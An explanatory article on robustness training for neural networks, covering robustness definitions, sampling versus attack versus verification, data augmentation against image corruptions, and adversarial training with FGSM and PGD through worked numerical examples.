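# Robustness training for neural networks: data augmentation, adversarial training and training under logical constraints

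## What robustness means and three ways to measure it

Robustness training is a group of methods for keeping a neural network's behaviour stable when its input changes slightly. A network that reads handwritten digits can classify 98 of 100 test images correctly, then misread all of them after small, well-chosen changes to the pixels. To reduce such errors, engineers mostly train on altered copies of the data, on the most damaging alterations that a search can find, or with a penalty for breaking a logical formula that describes the wanted behaviour. Other methods train the network specifically to make its robustness mathematically provable.

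Robustness is also the property that researchers most often try to prove about neural networks. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, attributes this partly to its generality. Nobody can define recognising a cat mathematically, so nobody can prove that a network does it, but the requirement that small changes to the input should not change the output makes sense for almost any task. There are several ways to write this requirement as a formula, and the same network can satisfy one and violate another.

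### From pixels to a predicted class

A neural network is a function, built from layers, that takes a list of numbers and returns another. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes the results through an activation function, which is usually simple. For example, the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a tiny network with one input x might compute max(0, 2x + 1). Training adjusts the weights and constants.

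A classifier has one output for each class. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that this field uses constantly, the input is 28 × 28 = 784 pixel values between 0 and 1, and there are ten outputs. The raw outputs, or logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is also the highest logit. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same result.

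Training needs a number that measures how wrong the network is, usually the cross-entropy loss for classifiers. The loss on one image is −log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability the network gives to the true class t. It is about 0.1 when pₜ is 0.9, about 0.67 at 0.51, and 4.6 at 0.01. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and then moves the weights a small step the opposite way. It repeats this many thousands of times on small batches of images.

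### Adversarial examples and the perturbation set

The same gradient calculation can be used to attack a network by keeping the weights fixed and changing the input. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a chosen wrong label, and called the results adversarial examples. On AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, the changes averaged 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. On small MNIST networks with a test error of about 2%, changes averaging roughly 0.06 raised the error to 100%, while random noise left it below 3% even at a standard deviation of 0.1.

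To say that a network resists such changes, one first has to fix which changes count. The usual way is to pick a distance and a radius ε (epsilon). The perturbation set of an image x then contains every image x′ within distance ε of it. Two distances dominate:

- the L∞ distance, ‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, which is the largest change to any single pixel;
- the L2 distance, ‖x′ − x‖₂ = √(Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²), which is the ordinary straight-line distance.

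The choice of norm matters because an L∞ set of radius ε around a 784-pixel image contains images at an L2 distance of up to 28ε. The distance reaches 28ε when every pixel changes by ε.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a reason for preferring L∞ on images. A file with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes below that size, however many pixels they affect. This argument only supports very small radii. For MNIST, where they used ε = 0.25, they argued instead that nearly all pixels are either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits. Neither argument shows that the perturbation set includes every harmless change. Rotating a digit by a few degrees leaves it readable but can change individual pixels from black to white, which puts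 the image far outside any small L∞ set.

### Four properties that go by the name of robustness

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) distinguished four properties that the training literature had tended to conflate. In the table, x is the original input, t is its true class and f is the network's output. Each condition must hold for every x′ in the perturbation set of x.

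| Property | Condition on every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | f(x′)ₜ ≥ f(x′)ᵢ for every class i |
| Strong classification robustness | f(x′)ₜ ≥ η |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ |

Classification robustness means that the network predicts the true class for every input in the set. The set includes x itself, so an image that the network misclassifies unaltered is not robust. The share of robust images therefore cannot exceed the clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

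Strong classification robustness replaces the comparison between classes with a threshold η on the score of the true class. It comes from *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019), a system for training networks on logical constraints, which uses a threshold of 0.52. If the scores are softmax probabilities and η is above 0.5, the property implies classification robustness, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the other classes together have less than half. This implication doesn't hold when η is below 0.5. With η = 0.35, for example, probabilities of 0.40 for the true class, 0.45 for a rival and 0.15 for the rest pass the threshold but give the wrong answer. Classification robustness also doesn't imply the strong property, since a true class at 0.40 wins against rivals at 0.35 and 0.25 but falls short of 0.52.

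This depends on the scores being probabilities. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, set the threshold on a logit instead, and point out that such a threshold does not prevent the label from changing. If the true class has a logit of 3 and another class has a logit of 5, the true class passes a threshold of 0.7, but the network predicts the other class. Adding a constant to all the logits does not change the prediction, so the size of a single logit does not show which class wins. The name "strong" is misleading in that setting. The same caution applies to the networks in the experiments of Casadio and colleagues, whose final function clips the scores to the range from −100 to 100, where 0.52 has no special meaning.

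Classification robustness can go into a DL2-style training loss if it is stated as a list of comparisons between the true class and each other class, as the table shows. This avoids picking the largest output, which is not a differentiable operation. Casadio and colleagues thought that operation kept classification robustness out of such a loss, and gave this as a reason for accepting the threshold. Fischer and colleagues had already translated class predictions into these comparisons in DL2's query language, and Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on exactly that list.

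Standard robustness requires the network's outputs on x and x′ to differ by at most δ, regardless of the true label. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) uses it on MNIST with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, so changing every pixel by up to 0.3 must not change any output by more than 0.05. Casadio and colleagues consider it an advantage that this definition ignores the label, because a penalty that uses the true label conflates stability with correctness. But a useless network that returns the same output for every image also satisfies standard robustness, even with δ = 0.

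Lipschitz robustness limits the change in the output to at most L times the change in the input. It implies standard robustness: since ‖x′ − x‖ is at most ε, the output moves by at most L · ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ εL, so standard robustness holds with δ = εL. With the values that Casadio and colleagues trained on, ε = 0.1 and L = 10, the Lipschitz condition caps the movement at 1, while their standard condition allowed 10. However, the constant L is hard to interpret. Distances between images and distances between outputs are each meaningful, but few people could say what the right ratio between them is for handwritten digits.

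#### Does every network have a Lipschitz constant?

Standard robustness does not imply Lipschitz robustness, but Casadio and colleagues overstate the point. They write that some standard-robust models fail the Lipschitz condition for every L, because for any fixed L one can shrink the distance between x and x′ until the inequality no longer holds.

For a fixed ReLU network this is false, and Szegedy and colleagues had shown why in 2013. Take one layer, ReLU(Wx + b). The ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers, so the outputs for x and x′ differ by at most ‖W(x − x′)‖₂, which is at most ‖W‖ · ‖x − x′‖₂, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector. Passing through K layers multiplies the factors, so the whole network satisfies the Lipschitz condition with

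L = ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖

which is some finite number. Changing from L2 to L∞ changes the number and leaves it finite.

The mistake is in the order of "for every" and "there is". Consider a network with one input that computes ReLU(ku) − ReLU(ku − δ), where u = x′ − x. Its output climbs from 0 to δ with slope k and then stays flat. The output never changes by more than δ, so the network is standard-robust for every k, and its smallest Lipschitz constant over a wide enough set is k. For any L, a network of this form with k > L violates the Lipschitz condition, but each network satisfies it with L = k. A single network could violate the condition for every L only if its output had a jump or an infinitely steep slope.

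*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives Lipschitz constants of 1 for ReLU and 1/2 for softmax. Self-attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different words, has no single constant that works for all inputs, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. It does have one on any bounded region, such as a perturbation set.

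It is easy to show that L exists but harder to find a value small enough to be useful. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) notes that layer-by-layer bounds like this can be very large and unrealistic. The eight layer bounds that Szegedy and colleagues list for AlexNet multiply to about 790,000. A more careful analysis in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives 2,510 for AlexNet and 9.67 × 10¹² for GoogleNet, a deeper classifier. The largest ratios of output change to input change in its samples were 0.007 and 0.05, respectively, and the true constants lie between these ratios and the bounds. Szegedy and colleagues rightly concluded that a small bound guarantees that no adversarial examples exist nearby, but a large one does not show that any do.

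#### Why standard and classification robustness can disagree

The two properties that concern the label are, in general, neither stronger nor weaker than the two that limit how much the output changes. Casadio and colleagues show this with an ambiguous digit that a network correctly classifies as a 7, with a probability of only 51%. Suppose standard robustness allows probabilities to move by 5 percentage points.

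Neither classification robustness nor standard robustness implies the other. In one case, a small change to the input raises the probability of 7 from 51% to 91%. The predicted class is still 7, so classification robustness holds, but standard robustness fails because the probability has moved by 40 points. In another case, the change lowers the probability from 51% to 49% and the prediction flips to 9. Classification robustness then fails, even though the probability has moved by only 2 points and standard robustness holds.

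The disagreement can occur only when the true class has a narrow lead over another class. If no output can change by more than δ, the true class can lose at most δ and another class can gain at most δ, so a network that classifies x correctly with a lead of more than 2δ keeps its prediction throughout the set. For example, if the network correctly classifies a digit as a 7 with 85% probability, the 7 leads every other class by at least 70 points, so limiting each output's change to 5 points guarantees that the prediction stays the same.

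Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding the classification properties where possible, because they assume that no true boundary between classes runs through any perturbation set. That seems right for data with many ambiguous images. It is less convincing for a system that acts only on the label, since a change of label from 7 to 9 then matters but a jump in confidence from 51% to 91% does not. Casadio and colleagues themselves grant that the assumption usually holds for datasets that give each image a single label.

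### Sampling, attacking and proving

All four properties must hold for every x′ in a perturbation set, which contains far too many images to check one by one. This leaves three ways to score a network on a test set. In each, P(x′) denotes the condition that the property requires x′ to meet.

Random sampling draws n points, say uniformly, from the perturbation set of each test input and records the fraction at which P holds, averaged over the test set. It estimates how often a user would run into a violation of P by accident.

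An attack searches the perturbation set for a violation. The usual choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the set whenever a step leaves it. The score is the share of test inputs for which the attack finds no violation. For classification robustness this is the attack accuracy; for a logical constraint in general, Casadio and colleagues call it constraint security. (Fischer and colleagues had called the same thing constraint accuracy, a name that Casadio and colleagues then gave to the random-sampling score, so the older figures need careful reading.)

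A proof covers the whole set. For each test input, a program called a verifier tries to prove or refute that P holds for every x′. The score is the share of test inputs for which it proves P. This score is called certified accuracy for classification robustness and verified satisfaction for other constraints.

The attack score can only err upwards. Every point that the attack returns belongs to the perturbation set, so if P holds on the entire set it holds at that point too, and an input with a proof must survive every attack. Surviving an attack shows only that this particular search came back empty. A verifier can err in the other direction, by running out of time on an input that is in fact robust. Hence, for any network and any condition:

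share proved ≤ share truly robust ≤ share surviving the attack

A gap between the attack result and the verifier result may come from adversarial examples that the attack missed or from proofs that the verifier did not finish. The two numbers alone are not enough to tell which.

The number of violations an attack misses can depend on the loss it maximizes. Flinkow and colleagues attacked the same group of MNIST networks using two different losses. When the attack used the loss the networks were trained on, it found no violation for 94.7% of test images. With the other loss, that figure fell to 0.3%.

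Random sampling is the least reliable of the three measures, according to Flinkow and colleagues. Their ordinarily trained MNIST networks had a clean accuracy of 97.6%. At ε = 0.2, the networks classified 94.0% of random samples correctly, but none of the images under attack. The verifier proved no cases robust and never timed out, so it refuted robustness in every case it examined. Casadio and colleagues had the same problem, with random-sampling scores of 100% and above 98%, and left those results out of their discussion because they considered them deceptive.

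### A linear score with 784 weights

A short calculation shows where the difference comes from. Suppose a score s(x) = w·x + b separates two digits, positive for one and negative for the other, and each of the 784 weights is either +0.01 or −0.01. An image has a score of 0.2, which is its margin, or how far the score must fall before the prediction changes. The radius is ε = 0.1 in L∞ distance. For now, we ignore the limit that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1.

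Adding a perturbation r to the image changes the score by w·r = Σᵢ wᵢrᵢ. Each term is at its lowest when rᵢ has the full size ε and the opposite sign to wᵢ, and nothing stops every pixel from doing this at once. The worst possible change is therefore

−ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ| = −0.1 × 784 × 0.01 = −0.784

and the score falls from 0.2 to −0.584. The attack has plenty to spare. Altering 201 of the pixels by 0.1 would be enough, or all of them by 0.026.

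Now let r be random, with each pixel change drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. One such change has a standard deviation of 0.1/√3 ≈ 0.058. The 784 contributions are independent and mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of

0.01 × 0.058 × √784 ≈ 0.016

The margin is more than twelve times that. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tail bound, implies that the chance of a random perturbation flipping the prediction is below one in a hundred billion, so a tester could sample random perturbations for years without finding one that does.

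The random perturbation has a typical L2 length of about 1.6, against 2.8 for the worst one, so the main difference is direction. The attack lines up with the weights, while the noise has a random direction. The worst-case effect on the model's output also grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and the effect of noise only with its square root, so larger images widen the gap. Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that even a linear model has the problem, without any complicated pockets. The example here supports them, because its adversarial images fill the whole region beyond a flat boundary and random sampling still misses them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier for 3s and 7s, which had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on worst-case ones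 at ε = 0.25.

The calculation also gives a proof. The prediction is safe over the whole perturbation set exactly when

margin > ε · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Here 0.2 is less than 0.784, so the property fails. Restoring the limits on pixel values helps a little, because a pixel that is already fully black or white can move only one way. If that blocked the harmful direction for half of the pixels, the worst shift would still be 0.392, which is more than 0.2. The result also depends on how distance is measured. In an L2 set of the same radius 0.1, the worst shift is ε · ‖w‖₂ = 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.028, which is less than 0.2, so the same image passes.

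For a linear score, then, the same calculation gives both the best attack and the proof. A ReLU network has no short formula for its worst case, because its units switch on and off as the input moves, which changes the effective weights. Training therefore has to replace "for every x′" with something computable. Data augmentation uses samples. Adversarial training uses the worst point that an attack can find, and training on logical constraints usually does the same. Certified training uses an upper bound on the true worst case.

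## Data augmentation: training on altered copies

The simplest way to make a network robust to altered inputs is to include some in its training data. An engineer picks changes that should not affect the correct label, such as light noise, a small rotation, a crop or a shift in colour. Each time an image is used in training, the program picks one of these changes at random, applies it, and computes the loss on the altered image with the original label. Over 100 passes through the data, the network trains on about 100 versions of each image. This works with any kind of network and usually adds little computation.

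Whether a change preserves the label depends on the task. Mirroring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its label, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a colour swap that can turn one kind of bird into another. A method called Mixup avoids this problem by changing the label as well. It blends two images pixel by pixel and their labels in the same proportions, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog".

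### An average over chosen changes

Let T be a random change, drawn from a distribution Q that the engineer has chosen. Augmentation looks for the network f that minimises

E_x E_T [ loss(f(T(x)), t) ]

which is the loss averaged over the training images x, with labels t, and over the changes T. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, use this objective for fog, blur and similar damage to images. Robustness over a whole perturbation set calls for a different one:

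E_x [ max_x′ loss(f(x′), t) ]

where x′ ranges over the perturbation set of x. Suppose an image has 1,000 possible changes, and the loss is 0.1 on 999 of them and 10 on the last. The average is about 0.11 and the maximum is 10. A training program that draws changes at random will rarely meet the bad one, and the average looks fine without it.

The average also depends on Q. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as the probability of a correct answer when corruptions occur at their real-world frequencies. Nobody knows those frequencies, so their benchmark weights every type of corruption equally.

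### Noise as a penalty on the weights

For a linear model one can work out exactly what training with noise does. Let the model compute w·x, let t be a numerical target, and use the squared error as the loss. Add noise r to the input, independent for each pixel, with mean zero and variance σ². The error becomes

(w·(x + r) − t)² = (w·x − t)² + 2(w·x − t)(w·r) + (w·r)²

Now average over the noise. The middle term disappears because w·r has mean zero. In the last term, products of noise from two different pixels also average to zero, and each pixel contributes σ²wᵢ². This leaves

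(w·x − t)² + σ² Σᵢ wᵢ²

Training with noise is therefore the same as training without noise but with a penalty on the squared weights, which statisticians call ridge regression. The equivalence is exact for linear regression, as *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes, so it holds for any amount of noise.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the result to neural networks. Small noise acts as a penalty on the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs; in a linear model those derivatives are the weights. The calculation also produces a term with second derivatives, multiplied by the difference between output and target. Bishop showed that this term vanishes at the minimum, to the order of the approximation, because the output for each input there equals the average target for that input. This assumes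 plenty of data and a network flexible enough to output that average.

This penalty does little against a worst-case L∞ change, which moves a linear score by ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|. Suppose 100 pixels always have the same brightness. The model gives clean images the same score whether it puts a weight of 1 on one of these pixels or a weight of 0.01 on all 100. Spreading the weight cuts the noise penalty from σ² to σ²/100, so training with noise strongly favours it. But Σᵢ |wᵢ| is 1 in both cases, so an attacker who may change every pixel by ε can move the score equally far. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't help either, since the margin shrinks with them.

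For the 784-weight score from the previous section, uniform noise of up to ±0.1 per pixel adds only 0.00026 to the average squared error. The worst change within the same limits can add about 0.61, or 2,352 times as much, to the error of an image that the model fits perfectly.

### Fog, blur and other corruptions

Augmentation is much better suited to damage that isn't designed to fool the network. The standard test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. They applied 15 types of corruption, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. Researchers are supposed to test on these corruptions without training on them.

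Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet. For corruption type c, with E the error rate at severity s,

CE_c = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, had an mCE of 76.7 after training on clean images.

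AugMix was one of the early methods to improve on this by a wide margin. It alters an image as follows:

1. Build three chains, each of one to three random operations such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colour levels, at random strengths.
2. Apply each chain to the original image and average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend this average with the original image, again in a random proportion.

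The program makes two such copies of every image. The training loss is the cross-entropy on the original plus a penalty for differences between the predicted probabilities on the original and the two copies. Like standard robustness, this penalty does not depend on the label.

On ResNet-50, AugMix lowered the mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and the error on clean images from 23.9% to 22.4%. (The starting mCE differs from the 76.7 above because training recipes vary, so comparisons are only safe within one paper.) Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The error was 26.9% with ordinary training, 17.0% with one random chain per image and 11.2% with the full method, so most of the gain came from variety alone.

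### Corruptions unlike the training changes

Hendrycks and colleagues designed AugMix without contrast, brightness and other operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, but the test corruptions may still not be new to the network. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021), networks trained on overlaid geometric changes did well on motion blur without training on blur. Overlaying several shifted copies of an image makes it look blurred.

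Mintun and his co-authors measured this similarity using the internal features of a classifier. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the distance from the corruption to the nearest augmentation sample correlated well with the error. Only a few samples need to be close to the corruption for the error to be low. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

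They then wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C, at severities that made the new set about equally hard for an ordinary network. AugMix reduced the error on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 49.2%, but on the new set only from 57.7% to 52.4%. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square patch of the image, did about as well on ImageNet-C, at 49.3%, but its error on the new set was 56.6%, barely better than with no special augmentation. So a narrow method can match a broad one on one set of corruptions and do worse on another. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) reports an extreme case, in which a network trained on uniform noise performed close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa.

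More recent methods do better on both kinds of test. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) combined ordinary random changes with a million computer-generated images, and restyled some of the training images to look like paintings. The table compares their best networks with a baseline that used only basic crops and flips. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

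| Test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.6 → 97.0 | 77.4 → 83.1 | 62.0 → 74.7 |
| 15 standard corruptions | 71.6 → 93.5 | 48.1 → 74.9 | 24.7 → 50.2 |
| Dissimilar corruptions | 70.5 → 88.4 | 46.7 → 64.3 | 31.0 → 45.9 |

The gains on dissimilar corruptions are about 60% to 80% as large as those on the standard ones. Longer training accounts for one or two points of the gain on the standard corruptions. TrivialAugment is a simple method that applies a randomly chosen operation to each image. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy on the standard corruptions from 48.1% to 65.0% without any generated or repainted images, which is a little under two thirds of the full gain.

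Augmentation alone has brought slower progress on full-size ImageNet photographs. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with AugMix and got an mCE of 72.8, against 76.7 without it. Their own method compares the outputs of the network's first filters on clean and corrupted images, keeps the half whose outputs change less, and replaces the other filters with flipped and shuffled copies of the ones it kept. Adding this method to AugMix lowered the mCE to 68.1, but the score on the dissimilar corruptions worsened slightly, from 74.8 to 75.4. Changing the network helped far more. ConvNeXt-base, a newer and larger design with a modern training recipe, had an mCE of 53.6, which the method lowered to 50.7.

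### Models trained on web images

ImageNet-C scores are hard to interpret for models trained on web images. *DINOv3* (2025), which describes a large general-purpose vision model, reports the best ImageNet-C result among the models in its comparison. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that web images already include plenty of noise, blur and compression damage. A high score may mean that a model generalises well or only that it trained on similarly damaged images.

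Li and colleagues therefore designed six artificial distortions that are rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiles of other photographs or covering it with stickers. One large model sorted clean images into 16 broad classes with 99.8% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 45.2% on the mosaics and 24.6% on the stickered images. After training on the distortions, it reached 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distorted images still contained much of the information needed to classify them. Across all six distortions, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants overall, whereas people had been far ahead a few years earlier.

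Models that answer questions about images still have unexpected weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open models from four families, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, on 133 corrupted versions of its test images. On one set of visual questions, a severe change in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while a mild glass-blur effect lowered it by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and stretching the image. Turning images upside down also lowered accuracy more than most severe corruptions did, although some of that loss may not reflect a weakness in the models, since a flip can change the right answer to a question about what is above what.

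### Do the gains carry over to attacks?

There is less evidence on whether robustness to everyday corruptions protects a network against attacks, but it suggests not. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can be robust to random noise and still be vulnerable to attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a practical example in Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed but that still made a network's predictions considerably more stable under everyday changes. Protection against attacks doesn't bring much corruption robustness either. In the AugMix experiments on CIFAR-10-C, the average error was 29.0% with ordinary training, 27.2% with training on adversarial examples and 12.5% with AugMix.

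### What a clean run of random tests guarantees

Augmentation by itself guarantees nothing about the finished network. Testing that network on fresh random changes does give a guarantee, though a limited one. Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of the changes drawn from Q. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

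because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. If a tester sees no failure in n draws, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With 3,000 clean draws, for example, the limit is 0.1%.

The draws must be made after training has finished, and they must match the claim. A thousand random rotations of one image support a claim about that image, but a claim about images in general needs a new image for each draw. The bound also applies only to Q, so a network that passes 3,000 tests with mild fog may fail in heavy fog.

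Passing random tests does not show that a classifier can withstand changes chosen by an attacker. The 784-weight score would almost certainly pass a million random tests, and the resulting limit of three failures in a million would be correct for random changes, yet an attacker can flip its prediction every time. Random noise can support a worst-case guarantee for a different classifier, one that votes over many noisy copies of each input, but proving that guarantee takes an additional argument.

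### Why rotations are easier to cover than pixel noise

Random testing is much more informative when the changes have few parameters. Suppose a network fails in a region that spans a tenth of the range of every parameter. With one parameter, such as the angle of rotation, a random draw lands in that region with probability 0.1, so 30 draws find it with at least 95% probability. With an angle and two shifts, the probability per draw falls to 0.001, and the same chance of finding it takes about 3,000 draws. With 784 independent pixel changes, the probability is 10⁻⁷⁸⁴, and no feasible number of draws is likely to find the region.

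When a transformation has few parameters, one can also check a regular grid of their values. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) did this for MNIST digits with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction. Steps of one degree and one pixel would give 61 × 7 × 7 = 2,989 combinations, which a computer can check quickly, whereas trying just two values for each of 784 pixels would take about 10²³⁶. For rotations and shifts, the grid also finds more errors than attacks that follow the gradient, which get stuck because the loss goes up and down as the image turns. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) found that refining a grid to 7,500 combinations lowered the measured accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the coarser grid had missed little.

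Checking a grid of angles does not prove the prediction for every angle, since the network could fail between two grid points. A proof also needs a limit on how fast the outputs change. If no output can change by more than K per degree and the grid angles are h degrees apart, every angle is within h/2 of a grid angle, and no output can differ by more than Kh/2 from its value there. As with standard robustness, a lead of more than Kh at every grid angle therefore proves the prediction for all the angles in between.

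Changes such as rotation have only a few parameters, so training can move closer to the worst case with little extra computation. *Invariance-inducing regularization* describes worst-of-k training, which draws k random changes for each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. With k = 1, this is ordinary augmentation. For rotations, even a modest k gets close to the worst angle, but for pixel noise no practical k comes near the worst case, so the training program has to search for it.

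## Adversarial training: training on the worst case an attack finds

Adversarial training attacks every batch of training images before the network learns from it. The attack uses the network's current weights, so the altered images change as training goes on. Goodfellow and colleagues made this affordable in 2014 with an attack that needs only one extra gradient computation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, then gave the method the form that most later work uses. They looked for the weights θ that minimise

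ρ(θ) = E [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, t) ]

Here L is the loss, t is the true label of image x, and δ ranges over the changes the perturbation set allows. The inner maximisation is an attack on a network with fixed weights. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack returns. In statistics, min-max problems of this kind go back to Abraham Wald's work from 1939 onwards.

Adversarial training has a separate inner problem to solve for each image, and has to solve it again whenever the weights change. Solving it exactly is NP-hard for neural networks, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, so adversarial training uses approximations.

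### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the loss as if it were linear near x. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to pixel i, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

With each |δᵢ| limited to ε, the sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient. This gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

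The FGSM perturbation is exactly the worst case for a linear score. For a deep network it is an approximation that gets worse as ε grows, but it is often good enough to cause misclassification. At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the images that FGSM had altered. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained such a network on an equal mix of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images, which cut that error to 17.9%.

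Training on random noise of the same size left the error on FGSM images at 86.2% when the noise moved every pixel by exactly ε up or down, and at 90.4% when the noise was uniform. The effects of random changes to individual pixels mostly cancel out, so few noisy images are hard for the network to classify.

### Several steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, replaces the single large step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each. For L∞ perturbation sets it works as follows:

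1. Start at a random point in the perturbation set, by changing each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move each pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the sign of its gradient.
4. Project the result back into the set. Any pixel more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest allowed value, and all pixels stay between 0 and 1.
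5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If time allows, restart from a new random point and keep the image with the highest loss.

Suppose a pixel was originally 0.40, ε is 0.1 and the attack has already moved it to 0.48. A step of 0.04 takes it to 0.52, and the projection brings it back to 0.50. (The method climbs the loss, but the name comes from applying gradient descent to the negative loss.)

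Restarts help because the loss can have many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues used them for testing but not for training, since each image gets a new random start in the next pass through the data. They trained with 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST (ε = 0.3) and 7 steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255). A 7-step attack adds seven gradient computations to the one that ordinary training needs for each batch.

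### One update by hand

A linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and no constant gives the input (0.5, 0.5) a score of 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the input's label is +1, the logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.474.

With ε = 0.1, the worst change lowers the first input and raises the second, giving (0.4, 0.6). The score falls to 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the loss rises to log(1 + e^(−0.2)) = 0.598.

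Now the weights move. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is −x′ / (1 + e^s), where s is the score at the attacked point x′. Here 1 / (1 + e^0.2) is 0.450, so a step with learning rate 1 adds 0.450 × (0.4, 0.6) to the weights:

(2, −1) + (0.18, 0.27) = (2.18, −0.73)

The point (0.4, 0.6) is still the worst case because neither weight has changed sign. Its score is now about 0.43, and the worst-case loss has fallen from 0.598 to 0.500.

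An ordinary training step at the clean point would have given weights of about (2.19, −0.81) and a worst-case score of 0.39. Most of the difference from the adversarial step arises because the loss is higher at the attacked point, which makes the adversarial step longer. The direction also matters, because the ordinary step leaves the sum of the absolute weights at 3, while the adversarial step lowers it to 2.91.

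That sum determines how far an L∞ attack can move a linear score. With a constant b, the worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| − t(w·x + b)))

so adversarial training of a linear model subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights from every example's margin. (Goodfellow and colleagues print a version in which the label also multiplies the first term. That is right for t = +1, but for t = −1 it would reward large weights.)

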